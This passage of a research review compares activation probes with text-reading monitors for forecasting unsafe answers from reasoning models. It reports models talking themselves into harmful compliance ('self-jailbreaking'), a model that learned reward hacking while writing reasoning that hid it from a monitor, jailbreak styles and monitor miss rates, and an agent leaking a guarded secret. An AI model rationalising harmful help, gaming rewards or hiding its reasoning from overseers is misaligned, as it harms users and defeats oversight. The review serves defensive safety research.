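Models can recognise harm and still comply. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models that had learned to reason mainly from mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT prompts. Afterwards, the rate was between 60 and 95%. When asked directly whether the prompts were safe, the trained models classified 95 to 99% of them as unsafe, so they could still recognise harm.

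In many of these runs, the model reasoned its way into helping, though the user had given no justification for the request. When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defences. Others treated the request as fiction or looked for legal exceptions. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in roughly 20 to 60% of the harmful requests that succeeded, depending on the model. They used GPT-5 to identify the cases, and it had a precision of 93.9% and a recall of 93.0% on 250 traces labelled by hand. In more than 85% of the cases, the model also acknowledged in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal.

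Yong and Bach studied the effect inside s1.1-7B, the model for which Chan and colleagues' forecasts kept improving as the reasoning trace grew. They extracted one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm, then measured how far each sentence moved the hidden state along both. As a control, they kept the text before each self-jailbreaking sentence fixed and regenerated the sentence until the replacement contained no such argument.

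| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Regenerated without the argument | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Because of the control, the prompt and the earlier reasoning cannot explain the difference, so the result is persuasive evidence that the argument itself shifts the hidden states. To test the effect on the final answer, which this result does not directly measure, Yong and Bach pushed the hidden states back towards perceived harm after a self-jailbreaking sentence. Without the push, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the request, and stronger pushes led to more refusals.

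These results don't fully match the refusal cliff. Yin and colleagues describe a signal that stays high until the last tokens, while Yong and Bach describe one that weakens whenever the model produces an excuse to comply. The studies used different directions and mostly different models, so both patterns may occur. In the white-supremacist website example that Yong and Bach analyse sentence by sentence, the model first writes that promoting hate is often illegal, then suggests that the user is curious or writing a story, and later brings up a student researching extremism. Perceived harm falls and compliance rises over these steps, well before the answer. A probe applied to the hidden states during these steps might detect the change, though not at the first token.

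### What a late reversal does to an early alarm

Even a probe that read the model's current stance perfectly would mispredict the final answer if the model later reversed. It would raise a false alarm if the model switched to refusing, and miss an unsafe answer if the model switched to complying.

Suppose that a fifth of the way through 1,000 runs, 200 are heading for an unsafe answer and 800 for a safe one. Later, 10% of the first group return to refusal and 5% of the second switch to complying. If the probe flags the first group, 180 of its 200 alarms are correct, a precision of 90%. But 220 runs end in an unsafe answer and the probe misses 40 of them, so its recall is 82%. If 15% of the second group switched instead of 5%, recall would fall to 60%, while precision would stay at 90%. Because safe-looking runs are more numerous, even a low rate of switching among them produces many misses.

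A probe can miss fewer unsafe answers by checking again as the reasoning continues. Even if the change appears only at the marker that closes the reasoning, the model has not yet written the answer, so an alarm can still stop it. But an alarm that late avoids almost none of the computation used for reasoning.

Reversals towards refusal may be uncommon in current models. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scored the reasoning and answers of four models on 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts. Most of the reasoning stayed largely safe, and the models rarely explored harmful possibilities and then recovered. This suggests that late recoveries would cause few false alarms. However, Jiang and colleagues, using a different classifier, found that models in the DeepSeek series fairly often gave a safe answer after unsafe reasoning.

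Safety training can make such recoveries more common. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains models to notice that their reasoning has become unsafe and return to a refusal, so an early alarm on such a run would correctly flag the reasoning but mispredict the answer. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B on safety reasoning, and as few as 50 examples were enough to make it refuse more than 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of the traces behind its safe answers still contained self-jailbreaking. An alarm triggered by self-jailbreaking would have worked well on the original model, but it would go off in more than a third of the retrained model's safe runs.

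Training may also change how early a model's outcomes can be predicted. Ri and colleagues examined models after several kinds of safety training. When the training used traces from other models, the first-token probe's AUROC fell by 0.11 on average, while the number of swings that affected the answer stayed about the same. When it used the model's own traces, the first-token signal remained and those swings became rarer.

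## Probes compared with monitors that read the text

Probes have mostly outperformed text monitors at forecasting a reasoning model's answer from its chain of thought, but text monitors have done slightly better when given the finished answer. Text monitors were also better at forecasting in one test that compared different runs of the same prompt, though the probes in that test used another model's hidden states.

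### Forecasts from the whole trace

Chan and colleagues gave text monitors a harmful prompt and the model's reasoning, and had them predict whether the final answer would be safe. They gave GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1-nano and the reasoning model o4-mini written instructions and, in some tests, 100 labelled examples. They trained ModernBERT, a much smaller language model, on labelled reasoning traces. They also used the benchmarks' own harm classifiers to score the reasoning as if it were an answer, and counted harmful reasoning as a forecast of an unsafe answer.

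The linear probe had the highest F1 for safe answers in every test. The table shows its score on StrongREJECT with a 500-token thinking budget, next to the best score from ModernBERT, GPT-4.1-nano or a harm classifier.

| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text | PR-AUC, probe | PR-AUC, best text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
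| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

GPT-4.1-nano had the highest F1 of the text monitors on s1.1-7B, but it has no PR-AUC because it outputs only a label. For s1.1-7B, the probe led by 19 F1 points on SORRY-Bench and 9 on HarmBench, two other benchmarks. In the revised version of their paper, Chan and colleagues report an average gain of 13 points over the best alternative.

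The probe compares less well on PR-AUC than on F1. On PR-AUC, it is clearly ahead on s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B, about level on s1.1-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and behind on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. F1 depends on each monitor's threshold. The probe's threshold was learned from reasoning traces, while the harm classifiers used one intended for answers. PR-AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold, so much of the probe's F1 lead on the R1-distilled models may come from a better threshold rather than better information.

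Some of the text monitors were also weak baselines. About 45% of s1.1-32B's answers were safe, so a monitor that called every answer safe would have an F1 of 62. GPT-4.1-nano scored 51.6 and ModernBERT 42.1. ModernBERT's F1 ranged from 26 to 65 across models and benchmarks, and in some cases it varied by more than 10 points between training runs. It may have had too few distinct prompts to learn from. Its scores for R1-Distill-Llama-8B also match those for s1.1-7B to the last decimal, which may be a copying error. Chan and colleagues tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on the probe's training data, which would have made a much stronger baseline, but OpenAI's moderation policy blocked it.

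The probe's lead over the text classifiers grew a little on longer traces. Its F1 on s1.1-7B stayed around 70 at every length, while the text classifiers got slightly worse. The probe reads one hidden state however long the trace is, but a text classifier has to find the relevant sentences in a longer text.

### What people could tell from the reasoning

Six PhD students and one master's student in computer science, all familiar with language models, also forecast the answers for 60 traces. Some first received the same 100 labelled examples that trained the probe. They did no better than the students without examples, averaging an F1 of 0.52 and an accuracy of 76%, compared with 0.57 and 78%. They also agreed with each other less, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29 compared with 0.50.

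The probe had a higher F1 than either group of students and all of the language models, but the test had only 60 traces. If 27% of the answers were safe, as in the full dataset, only about 16 were safe, and one more or one fewer correct prediction among them would change recall by 6 points. The difference between the two groups of students is therefore not meaningful, and the ranking of monitors with similar scores is uncertain. The study is stronger evidence that people find the task hard. At the same 27%, always predicting an unsafe answer would be right 73% of the time, and the students did only slightly better.

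The students had no trouble reading the traces, which were in coherent English, but they couldn't find anything in the text that reliably indicated what the model would do. In interviews, some said they had relied on the length of the trace or on words such as "illegal", although neither consistently matched the outcome. Chan and colleagues suspect that the students who were given examples learned accidental patterns of this kind. Few of those students studied all 100 examples properly, because they estimated it would take 12 to 20 hours.

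### Traces that point the wrong way

In their revised paper, Chan and colleagues attribute most of the gap between probe and text classifiers to "performative CoTs", traces whose reasoning consistently contradicts the final answer. A text monitor can classify the reasoning in such a trace correctly and still forecast the wrong outcome.

This result shows where the errors occur, but it can overstate the advantage of a probe. The text of a performative trace is misleading by definition, so text monitors are almost certain to do badly on this subset. An operator also can't identify these traces in advance, because that requires the final answer. The average over all traces is a fairer measure of what a probe adds.

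Probes also miss many of the misleading traces. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues looked only at harmful answers that followed safe-looking reasoning, their probes caught roughly 40% of them at a false-positive rate of 5%. Adding features that describe how the probe's score changed during the reasoning made no significant difference. Catching 40% is still useful, since a classifier that rates the reasoning as safe misses all of these cases.

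### Prompted judges on a mixed stream of requests

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also gave the reasoning of their seven models to three other language models and asked whether the final response would be harmful. The prompts came from WildGuardMix, which includes benign requests. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the seven models.

| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 0.766 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | 0.806 |
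| Qwen3-Next-80B as judge | 0.822 |
| Maximum-pooled probe, template labels | 0.921 |
| Maximum-pooled probe, own-output labels | 0.960 |

The probe trained on the models' own outputs beat the best judge on every model, by 0.08 to 0.21, but training on examples of each model's behavior gave it an obvious advantage. The template probe is more comparable to the judges because it wasn't trained on the models' own answers. It still led by about 0.10 on average, though by less than 0.03 on Gemma-4-31B.

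The scoring may account for part of the gap. If a judge answers only yes or no, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, because it can't rank one "yes" above another. A judge that is right 82% of the time on each class therefore has an AUROC of 0.82. If its verdicts came from a graded score with a bell-curve distribution in each class, the AUROC of that score would be about 0.90. Even with a correction of that size, the best judge would score below both probes.

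A more serious limitation is that the judges had no training on this task. Their scores show how well a general-purpose model does when prompted, and a monitor trained for the task might do better from the same text.

### When the answer is there to judge

Guan and colleagues tested much stronger text monitors, but their main comparison covers answers from Qwen2.5-32B, a chat model that does not reason before it answers. The monitors judged a response either while the model was writing it or when it was complete, so they did not have to forecast anything. One text monitor was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, fine-tuned on the same 20,000 prompts and responses as the probes. The other was Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a released safety model that scores text as it arrives, used without further training.

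All the harmful responses came from two jailbreaks. One, called AIM, has the model play an amoral character, and the other forbids it from using refusal language. The first column of figures below is for complete responses. The other columns are for responses scored every 32 characters, with the position of the first alarm given as a share of the response.

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful responses caught | Median first alarm | Safe responses flagged |
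|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% |
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15.4% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

Both text monitors slightly outperformed every probe on complete responses. During generation, the two monitors performed very differently. Qwen3Guard caught the largest number of harmful responses and raised its alarms earliest. In a 300-token response, its median first alarm would come at about token 10, compared with about token 43 for the rolling probe. The fine-tuned monitor did worse than the last-token probe, probably because it was trained only on complete responses but had to score partial ones.

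The rolling probe raised the fewest false alarms. Out of 172 safe responses, it flagged about three and Qwen3Guard about ten. But the probe missed slightly more harmful responses, so whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does. The median alarm position covers only the responses that a monitor caught, and an early alarm did not necessarily come before the harmful content.

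Guan and colleagues then repeated the test on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that does reason. The text monitors received only the prompt and the answer. The probes also received the reasoning, but their hidden states came from running the smaller model's text through Qwen2.5-32B, a procedure called replay. On complete runs, the text monitors judged the answers better than the best probe, even without the reasoning. The fine-tuned monitor had an AUROC of 0.955, Qwen3Guard 0.916, and the best probe 0.887.

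Access to the reasoning allowed earlier alarms. The rolling probe raised an alarm before the answer began in 21.6% of harmful runs, while Qwen3Guard never did because it had no access to the reasoning. By the end of the answer, the probe had caught 58.7% of harmful runs and Qwen3Guard had caught 59.9%.

### Different runs of the same prompt

The same researchers ran an exploratory test that is the closest to a direct comparison of probes and text monitors at forecasting. They collected 1,250 runs of the Qwen3 reasoning model. For 82 of the prompts, some runs ended in a harmful answer and others in a safe one. Every monitor had to score each run before the answer. One set of text scores used only the prompt, and another used the prompt and the full reasoning. The probes again read replayed hidden states from Qwen2.5-32B.

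The within-prompt column gives the chance that a monitor scores a harmful run above a safe run of the same prompt.

| Input | Monitor | AUROC | PR-AUC | Harmful runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Within-prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.495 | 0.168 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 0.500 |
| Prompt text | Qwen3Guard | 0.513 | 0.151 | 6.9% | 9.9% | 0.500 |
| Replayed hidden states | Last-token probe | 0.432 | 0.140 | 5.3% | 5.2% | 0.476 |
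| Replayed hidden states | Mean probe | 0.640 | 0.294 | 11.6% | 2.6% | 0.611 |
| Replayed hidden states | Rolling probe | 0.696 | 0.345 | 25.4% | 4.3% | 0.597 |
| Replayed hidden states | Attention probe | 0.618 | 0.256 | 12.2% | 3.6% | 0.589 |
| Prompt and reasoning text | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.672 | 0.435 | 26.5% | 2.5% | 0.708 |
| Prompt and reasoning text | Qwen3Guard | 0.649 | 0.318 | 18.5% | 3.2% | 0.798 |

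The rolling probe has the highest AUROC, but only by 0.024, and the fine-tuned text monitor has the higher PR-AUC. At their chosen thresholds, the two caught nearly the same share of harmful runs, but the text monitor flagged fewer safe runs. Chance-level monitors have a PR-AUC of about 0.15 here, which implies roughly 190 harmful runs, so the difference between catching 25.4% and 26.5% of them is about two runs.

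Qwen3Guard, which reads the text, was clearly better than the probes at comparing runs of the same prompt. It ranked the harmful run higher about 80% of the time, compared with 61% for the best probe. Its overall AUROC was much lower, which suggests that its scores also depend on the topic. A topic that raises the score of every run doesn't affect comparisons within a prompt, but it adds noise to comparisons between different prompts.

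Guan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is worth monitoring, but they don't claim that hidden states are the best way to monitor it. Their test could not support a much stronger conclusion. None of the monitors was trained to forecast, since both the probes and the fine-tuned monitor learned from complete responses. More importantly, the hidden states came from a different model than the one that would write the answer.

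The result raises a doubt about the studies in which probes did better. Those studies computed their scores by comparing runs of different prompts, so much of the probes' lead could come from recognising which prompts a model tends to refuse.

### What a hidden state can add to the text

Information theory puts a limit on how much one kind of monitor can gain over another. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive such a limit for reasoning text. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y the property to predict, in this case whether the answer is unsafe. They compare the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with the best possible one that reads only the prompt. The difference in their accuracy, δ, satisfies

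0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, reading the reasoning can't improve accuracy. If it is 0.02 (in natural-log units), accuracy can rise by at most 20 percentage points. The bound is loose when the reasoning is very informative. For example, if a prompt leads to an unsafe answer half the time and the reasoning always reveals whether it will, the information is 0.69 and the bound is 118 percentage points, but the actual gain is 50.

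The same inequality applies to a probe, though Anwar and colleagues derive it for text. Suppose a monitor already has the prompt and the reasoning, and then also gets the hidden states H. Its gain is at most

√(2 I(Y; H | X, Z))

Strictly speaking, a model's hidden states contain no information about the outcome beyond what the text determines, because the model computes them from the prompt and the reasoning using fixed weights. Any randomness in the answer comes later, when the model samples its tokens. No activation probe could therefore outperform a perfect text monitor, meaning one that exactly captured how this model responds to every possible trace.

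Real text monitors are far from perfect, and a probe's advantage has to come from their errors. Anwar and colleagues separate these errors into two kinds. The information gap is the difference between the answers the monitor predicts and the answers the model tends to give. The elicitation error is the difference between the monitor's verdict on an answer and the correct verdict. If ε is the sum of the two, each measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the ideal.

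If a model complies in 90% of runs after concluding that a request is illegal, a monitor that predicts a refusal has a large information gap, even if it would instantly recognise the harmful answer. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, but for refusal the information gap looks more important. In Guan and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned monitor had an AUROC of 0.955 when it read the reasoning model's answers and 0.672 when it read only the reasoning. It was evidently much better at recognising harm than at predicting it. Two other things probably contributed to the drop: the monitor had never been trained on reasoning text, and some outcomes may still have been undecided when the reasoning ended.

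The information gap disappears if the model serves as its own monitor. One way is to let it finish the run several times from the current point and judge the answers, much as Ri and colleagues did when they sampled eight answers from each cut. This gives an excellent forecast but requires generating several answers each time. A probe on the model's own hidden states can approximate that forecast with little compute, because the model has already done most of the computation that determines what it writes next. Replayed hidden states don't have this advantage, because they show how Qwen2.5-32B processes the text, and Qwen2.5-32B also lacks information about what the smaller model will do.

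### A parallel from multiple-choice questions

The gap between probes and text monitors can depend on the task's difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: a probe, a text monitor, and forcing the model to answer immediately. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, but the text monitor couldn't identify the answer until later. On harder questions, the probe and the text monitor improved together as the reasoning progressed.

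The paper calls the reasoning on easy questions performative, but in a different sense from Chan and colleagues. Here the term means that the text continues after the model has in effect chosen an answer, even if the text is consistent with that answer.

An openly harmful request may resemble an easy question, since the model can settle on a refusal with little deliberation. If so, a probe's lead over a text monitor should be largest early in the trace. Ri and colleagues found accurate first-token forecasts, which is consistent with this. However, Chan and colleagues tested early forecasts only with probes, so their results do not show how much lead time a probe gains over a text monitor.

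Training can also widen or narrow the gap. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult maths problems with flawed scoring that gave full marks to any negative answer. A monitor penalised reasoning that revealed the trick, but the model learned to exploit the flaw while writing reasoning that looked genuine. Adding a reward for mutual information between the reasoning and the answer reduced this behaviour. The team also found that reasoning can become less revealing even when it isn't penalised. A comparison between probes and text monitors may therefore be out of date once a developer retrains the model.

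### Why the comparisons disagree

| Comparison | Task | Hidden states | Text monitors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Forecast, harmful prompts | The model's own | Prompted models, small fine-tuned classifier, harm classifiers | Probe ahead on F1, mixed on PR-AUC |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Forecast, mixed prompts | The model's own | Prompted models | Probe ahead |
| Guan and colleagues, chat model | Judge the answer | The model's own | Fine-tuned model, specialised safety model | Text slightly ahead |
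| Guan and colleagues, reasoning model | Forecast | Replayed | Fine-tuned model, specialised safety model | Text ahead within prompts, close overall |

Several things differ between the rows, so no single one can fully explain the results. The task is probably the most important. A finished answer already contains what the monitor has to judge, so hidden states can add little. The reasoning contains only hints about what this model will do, so a probe can help by using the model's own processing.

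The comparisons in the first two rows also favour the probes because the probes had labelled examples of the behaviour they were predicting, while most of the text monitors had only instructions. On a mixed stream of requests, even a crude trained text classifier might close much of the gap. Wang and colleagues found that word counts distinguished malicious prompts from benign ones nearly as well as probes did. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues include a baseline of this kind in their comparison of probes and text monitors. It is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which give more weight to words that are frequent in one trace but rare in the others. They also test prompted monitors with and without a confidence rating, which addresses the problem of yes-or-no verdicts.

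Replay puts the probes at a disadvantage in the last row, but it explains much less of the text monitors' lead than it might seem to. The text monitors were also slightly ahead on the chat model, where the probes had the model's own hidden states.

Which method scores best can depend on the metric, even within one experiment. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe has the highest F1, but a harm classifier has the highest PR-AUC. On the Qwen3 reasoning model, the rolling probe has the highest AUROC but scores below both text monitors within prompts. Scores across prompts are most relevant to an operator who wants to know which requests a model will mishandle, while the within-prompt score is the one needed to decide whether to stop one of several runs of the same prompt.

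A fairer test would fine-tune a capable language model on reasoning traces and train a pooled probe on the same traces and labels, using hidden states from the model that wrote the traces. It would score both monitors across prompts and within each prompt. None of the four comparisons in the table does all of this. Until one does, the evidence supports the claim that a probe forecasts better than a prompted language model, but not that it forecasts better than every monitor that reads the text.

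### Running costs

Probes need far less computation than monitors that read the text, provided they can use hidden states the model has already computed. Guan and colleagues estimated the number of extra arithmetic operations for one interaction of about 440 tokens.

| Monitor | Extra operations |
|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 10 thousand |
| Mean probe | 2.3 million |
| Rolling probe | 4.5 million |
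| Attention probe | 9.1 million |
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion parameters) | 3.4 trillion |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0 trillion |

The rolling probe does one multiplication and one addition for each of the 5,120 numbers in a token's hidden state, so 442 tokens take 2 × 442 × 5,120 operations, or about 4.5 million. A text monitor needs roughly two operations per parameter for every token, so Qwen3Guard needs about 750,000 times as many operations as the probe.

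The saving in practice is smaller than that ratio implies. Passing the same 442 tokens through the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model takes about 28 trillion operations, so Qwen3Guard adds around 12% to the computation and the rolling probe adds almost nothing. Switching from Qwen3Guard to the rolling probe would save an operator about 11% of the total, and less with a larger reasoning model. Larger probes save a little less. The neural-network probe that Chrabąszcz and colleagues built has up to 86 million parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, the largest version would use about 76 billion operations on the same text, which is about 17,000 times as many as the rolling probe uses and a forty-fifth as many as Qwen3Guard uses.

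Frequent checks can greatly increase the computation that text monitoring needs. A monitor that rereads a 240-sentence trace from the beginning after every sentence processes about 120 times as much text as it would in a single reading. Even a 4-billion-parameter monitor would then use about 14 times the computation of the 32-billion-parameter model's own pass. A streaming monitor avoids this by keeping its earlier calculations. Prompted judges may also use computation to write out their own reasoning. Chan and colleagues told their judges to think step by step, at any length.

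Replaying another model's text through Qwen2.5-32B to obtain hidden states takes about eight times as much compute as running Qwen3Guard, which removes the probe's advantage entirely. Someone with access only to the text, such as an outside auditor of a closed model, would therefore need more compute for a replay probe than for a text monitor and, based on Guan and colleagues' results, would usually get less accurate predictions.

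## Whether a probe carries over to new data, attacks and models

A claim that probes generalise can mean three different things.

| Claim | What the researchers retrain | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| The method works elsewhere | The whole probe | The model or the dataset |
| One probe works on new prompts | Nothing | The dataset or the type of attack |
| One probe works on another model | At most a translation between the two models' hidden states | The model |

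Chan and colleagues used five models and three benchmarks. They fitted a new probe in each setting and tested it on unseen prompts from the same benchmark, so their results support only the claim that the method works when a probe is trained for each setting. Ri and colleagues and Chrabąszcz and colleagues had similar success with other models, which makes the support for this claim strong for open models of up to 32 billion parameters. A developer with such a model and a few hundred harmful prompts can expect to build a useful probe, but these results don't show whether it will still work on prompts unlike those in its training set.

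### From one safety dataset to another

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix with template labels and applied them unchanged to Aegis, another public safety dataset. They also trained the second classifier, which uses the path of the probe's score, once on WildGuardMix and once on Aegis. The table gives the AUROC for forecasting harmful answers to Aegis prompts.

| Model | Fixed probe | Path classifier, trained on WildGuardMix | Path classifier, trained on Aegis |
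|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.734 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.875 | 0.863 | 0.932 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.789 | 0.803 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.726 | 0.810 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.720 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.307 | 0.802 | 0.933 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.462 | 0.835 | 0.907 |

Every fixed probe did worse on Aegis than on WildGuardMix's test prompts. The drop in AUROC ranged from 0.085 for Qwen3-4B to 0.555 for Gemma-4-12B. The Gemma-4-12B probe's AUROC on Aegis was 0.307, well below chance, so it usually scored runs with safe answers above runs with harmful ones. Presumably it had learned to use a feature that accompanies harmful answers in WildGuardMix but is more common before safe answers in Aegis.

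With the same probe, the path classifier trained on WildGuardMix reached an AUROC of 0.802 without any labels from Aegis. It can't have relied mainly on the probe's final score, which ranks the Aegis runs backwards, so other features of the path must have predicted unsafe answers in the same way in both datasets. Training on Aegis labels raised the AUROC to 0.933, so only about a fifth of the total improvement for this model required labels from the target data.

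Target labels mattered more for the Llama and Qwen models, whose fixed probes left less room for improvement. Their average AUROC was 0.769 with the fixed probe, 0.816 with the path classifier trained on WildGuardMix and 0.888 with the one trained on Aegis. Switching from WildGuardMix to Aegis labels accounted for about 60% of the total improvement.

The path classifier had another advantage over the fixed probe, because it was trained on the model's actual answers instead of template labels. On WildGuardMix prompts, adding the path classifier to Gemma-4-12B's template probe raised the AUROC to 0.976, only slightly above the 0.963 from retraining the probe on the model's own answers. Some of the improvement on Aegis may therefore come from the labels rather than the path. A fairer comparison on Aegis would use a fixed probe trained on the model's own answers.

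Chrabąszcz and colleagues also paired four training datasets with four test sets for each of the seven models, giving 112 combinations. The fixed probe scored below 0.70 in 34 of them. The path classifier did better in all 34, by an average of 0.217, but these were the cases with the most room for improvement. On ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to a chatbot, the fixed probe was already strong and the path classifier did little or no better.

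The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the 21.7-point gain needed target labels. In one appendix, the path classifier trains only on the probe's own dataset, so it needs none. Another describes cross-validation on the test sets, which would have given it target labels. The second account is probably out of date, because the paper mentions a change of protocol elsewhere. Even if the repair needs no target labels, an operator needs some to detect that the probe has failed.

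Adapting a probe to new data can slightly reduce its accuracy on the original data. On WildGuardMix, the path classifier trained on Aegis scored 0.011 to 0.021 below the fixed probe for the five Llama and Qwen models, but above it for the two Gemma models.

Transfer can also work much better in one direction than in the other. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues forecast wrong answers to maths problems, moving a path classifier from the competition problems in MATH to the school problems in GSM8K lowered its AUROC by 0.187, while moving one from GSM8K to MATH lowered it by only 0.033.

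### When the threshold fails but the ranking survives

Some of the most worrying results on transfer come from probes that classify prompts. Wang and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect on held-out prompts from their training datasets. On HarmBench, a dataset they had not trained on, the probes flagged only 0% to 30.5% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the training data.

These figures depend on a fixed threshold, and we can't tell from a threshold's failure on new data whether the probe's ranking of prompts has failed too. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged none of the HarmBench prompts and 10.2% of the prompts in Dolly, a benign dataset. The HarmBench scores could all lie just below the threshold and above the other 89.8% of the Dolly scores, giving an AUROC of 0.90, or they could lie below every Dolly score, giving an AUROC of 0.

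David and Fomin (2026) found in *Prompted to Discriminate* that a probe's ranking of prompts often holds up better. Using 13 benchmarks and three open models, they left out one benchmark at a time, trained a linear probe on the rest and measured how well it ranked the missing benchmark's malicious prompts above a shared pool of benign ones. With HarmBench left out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.81. Wang and colleagues' two probes on the same model had flagged only 7.5% and 29% of HarmBench. The different metric explains some of this contrast, and David and Fomin's more varied training data probably helped too.

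How well a probe carries over also depends on the model. David and Fomin tested their direction for malicious prompts on a source they had left out, and the AUROC was 0.96 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.74 for Gemma-4-12B. They raised the Gemma figure to 0.93 by adding a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input, and reading the hidden state at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the reply. Asking for a label of "A" or "B", without explaining what either meant, improved the ranking of prompts about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign".

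These prompt probes are not applied to any reasoning, and turning reasoning on can have the same effect as changing the data. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses a probe to detect whether a hint has changed Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question. A probe trained with reasoning turned off had a class-averaged F1 of 0.920 in that mode. When the model reasoned first, the same probe scored 0.775 and had to be retrained, even though the model's weights and the task were unchanged.

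### New types of attack

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, has the most detailed results by attack type. It compares how well probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and language models that read the same prompts detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included short prompts and multi-turn conversations but no long prompts or jailbreaks. The table gives the share of attacks each monitor missed.

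| Monitor | Short attacks | Attacks in long prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts mostly because it averages over the whole prompt. An attack of 10,000 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 tokens contributes about 1% of that average. The rolling attention probe uses windows of only ten tokens, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute the attack. Training an attention probe on long prompts also reduced its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but the training took 22 times as much compute.

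A better probe design helped less with multi-turn attacks, in which the user starts innocently and escalates. The rolling attention probe missed about a quarter of them, although its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many but flagged 19.7% of harmless conversations about security, compared with the probe's 11.5%.

This probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.6% of the same attacks without the jailbreak text. Perhaps the added text itself looks suspicious, in which case the low miss rate may not extend to jailbreaks that look ordinary. No probe or language model in the comparison was reliable against attackers who adapt to a monitor.

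These findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini, but those probes detect harmful requests, including ones the model would refuse. A probe that forecasts the answer instead might work better on a new attack, because an attack has to change the model's behaviour to succeed and the hidden states may reflect that change. It might also do worse if the attack leads to compliance through hidden states unlike any in the probe's training data.

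A comparison of checks made before and during the response would help to settle this. Mitra (2026) attempted one in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, with seven models and five types of attack. But in November 2026 Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave the experimental results unsupported, so they are no evidence for either kind of check. Mitra also makes a theoretical argument that doesn't depend on the experiments. If a defence acts only when a hidden state at one layer looks unlike the benign ones, it can't stop an attack whose hidden states look benign at that layer, however often it checks. This is close to true by definition, and it doesn't establish how often real attacks look benign at the layer being checked.

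No published study seems to have tested a reasoning-state probe on whole families of jailbreaks left out of its training data. Such a test would involve training the probe on some families, such as role-play and fictional framing, and measuring its forecasts on another. Chan and colleagues used disguised and undisguised harmful prompts only from the benchmarks they also trained on, and splitting those prompts at random would put the same tricks in both the training and test sets.

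The nearest test involves pressure from another AI agent. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, built six workplace scenarios in which one agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it never to share, and a second agent keeps asking for it. The first agent, GPT-OSS-20B, reasons before each reply or tool call. A linear probe scores every token of that reasoning and takes the highest score. Raghav trained the probe on five scenarios and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six. The probe identified the replies and tool calls that leaked the secret with an AUROC of 0.93.

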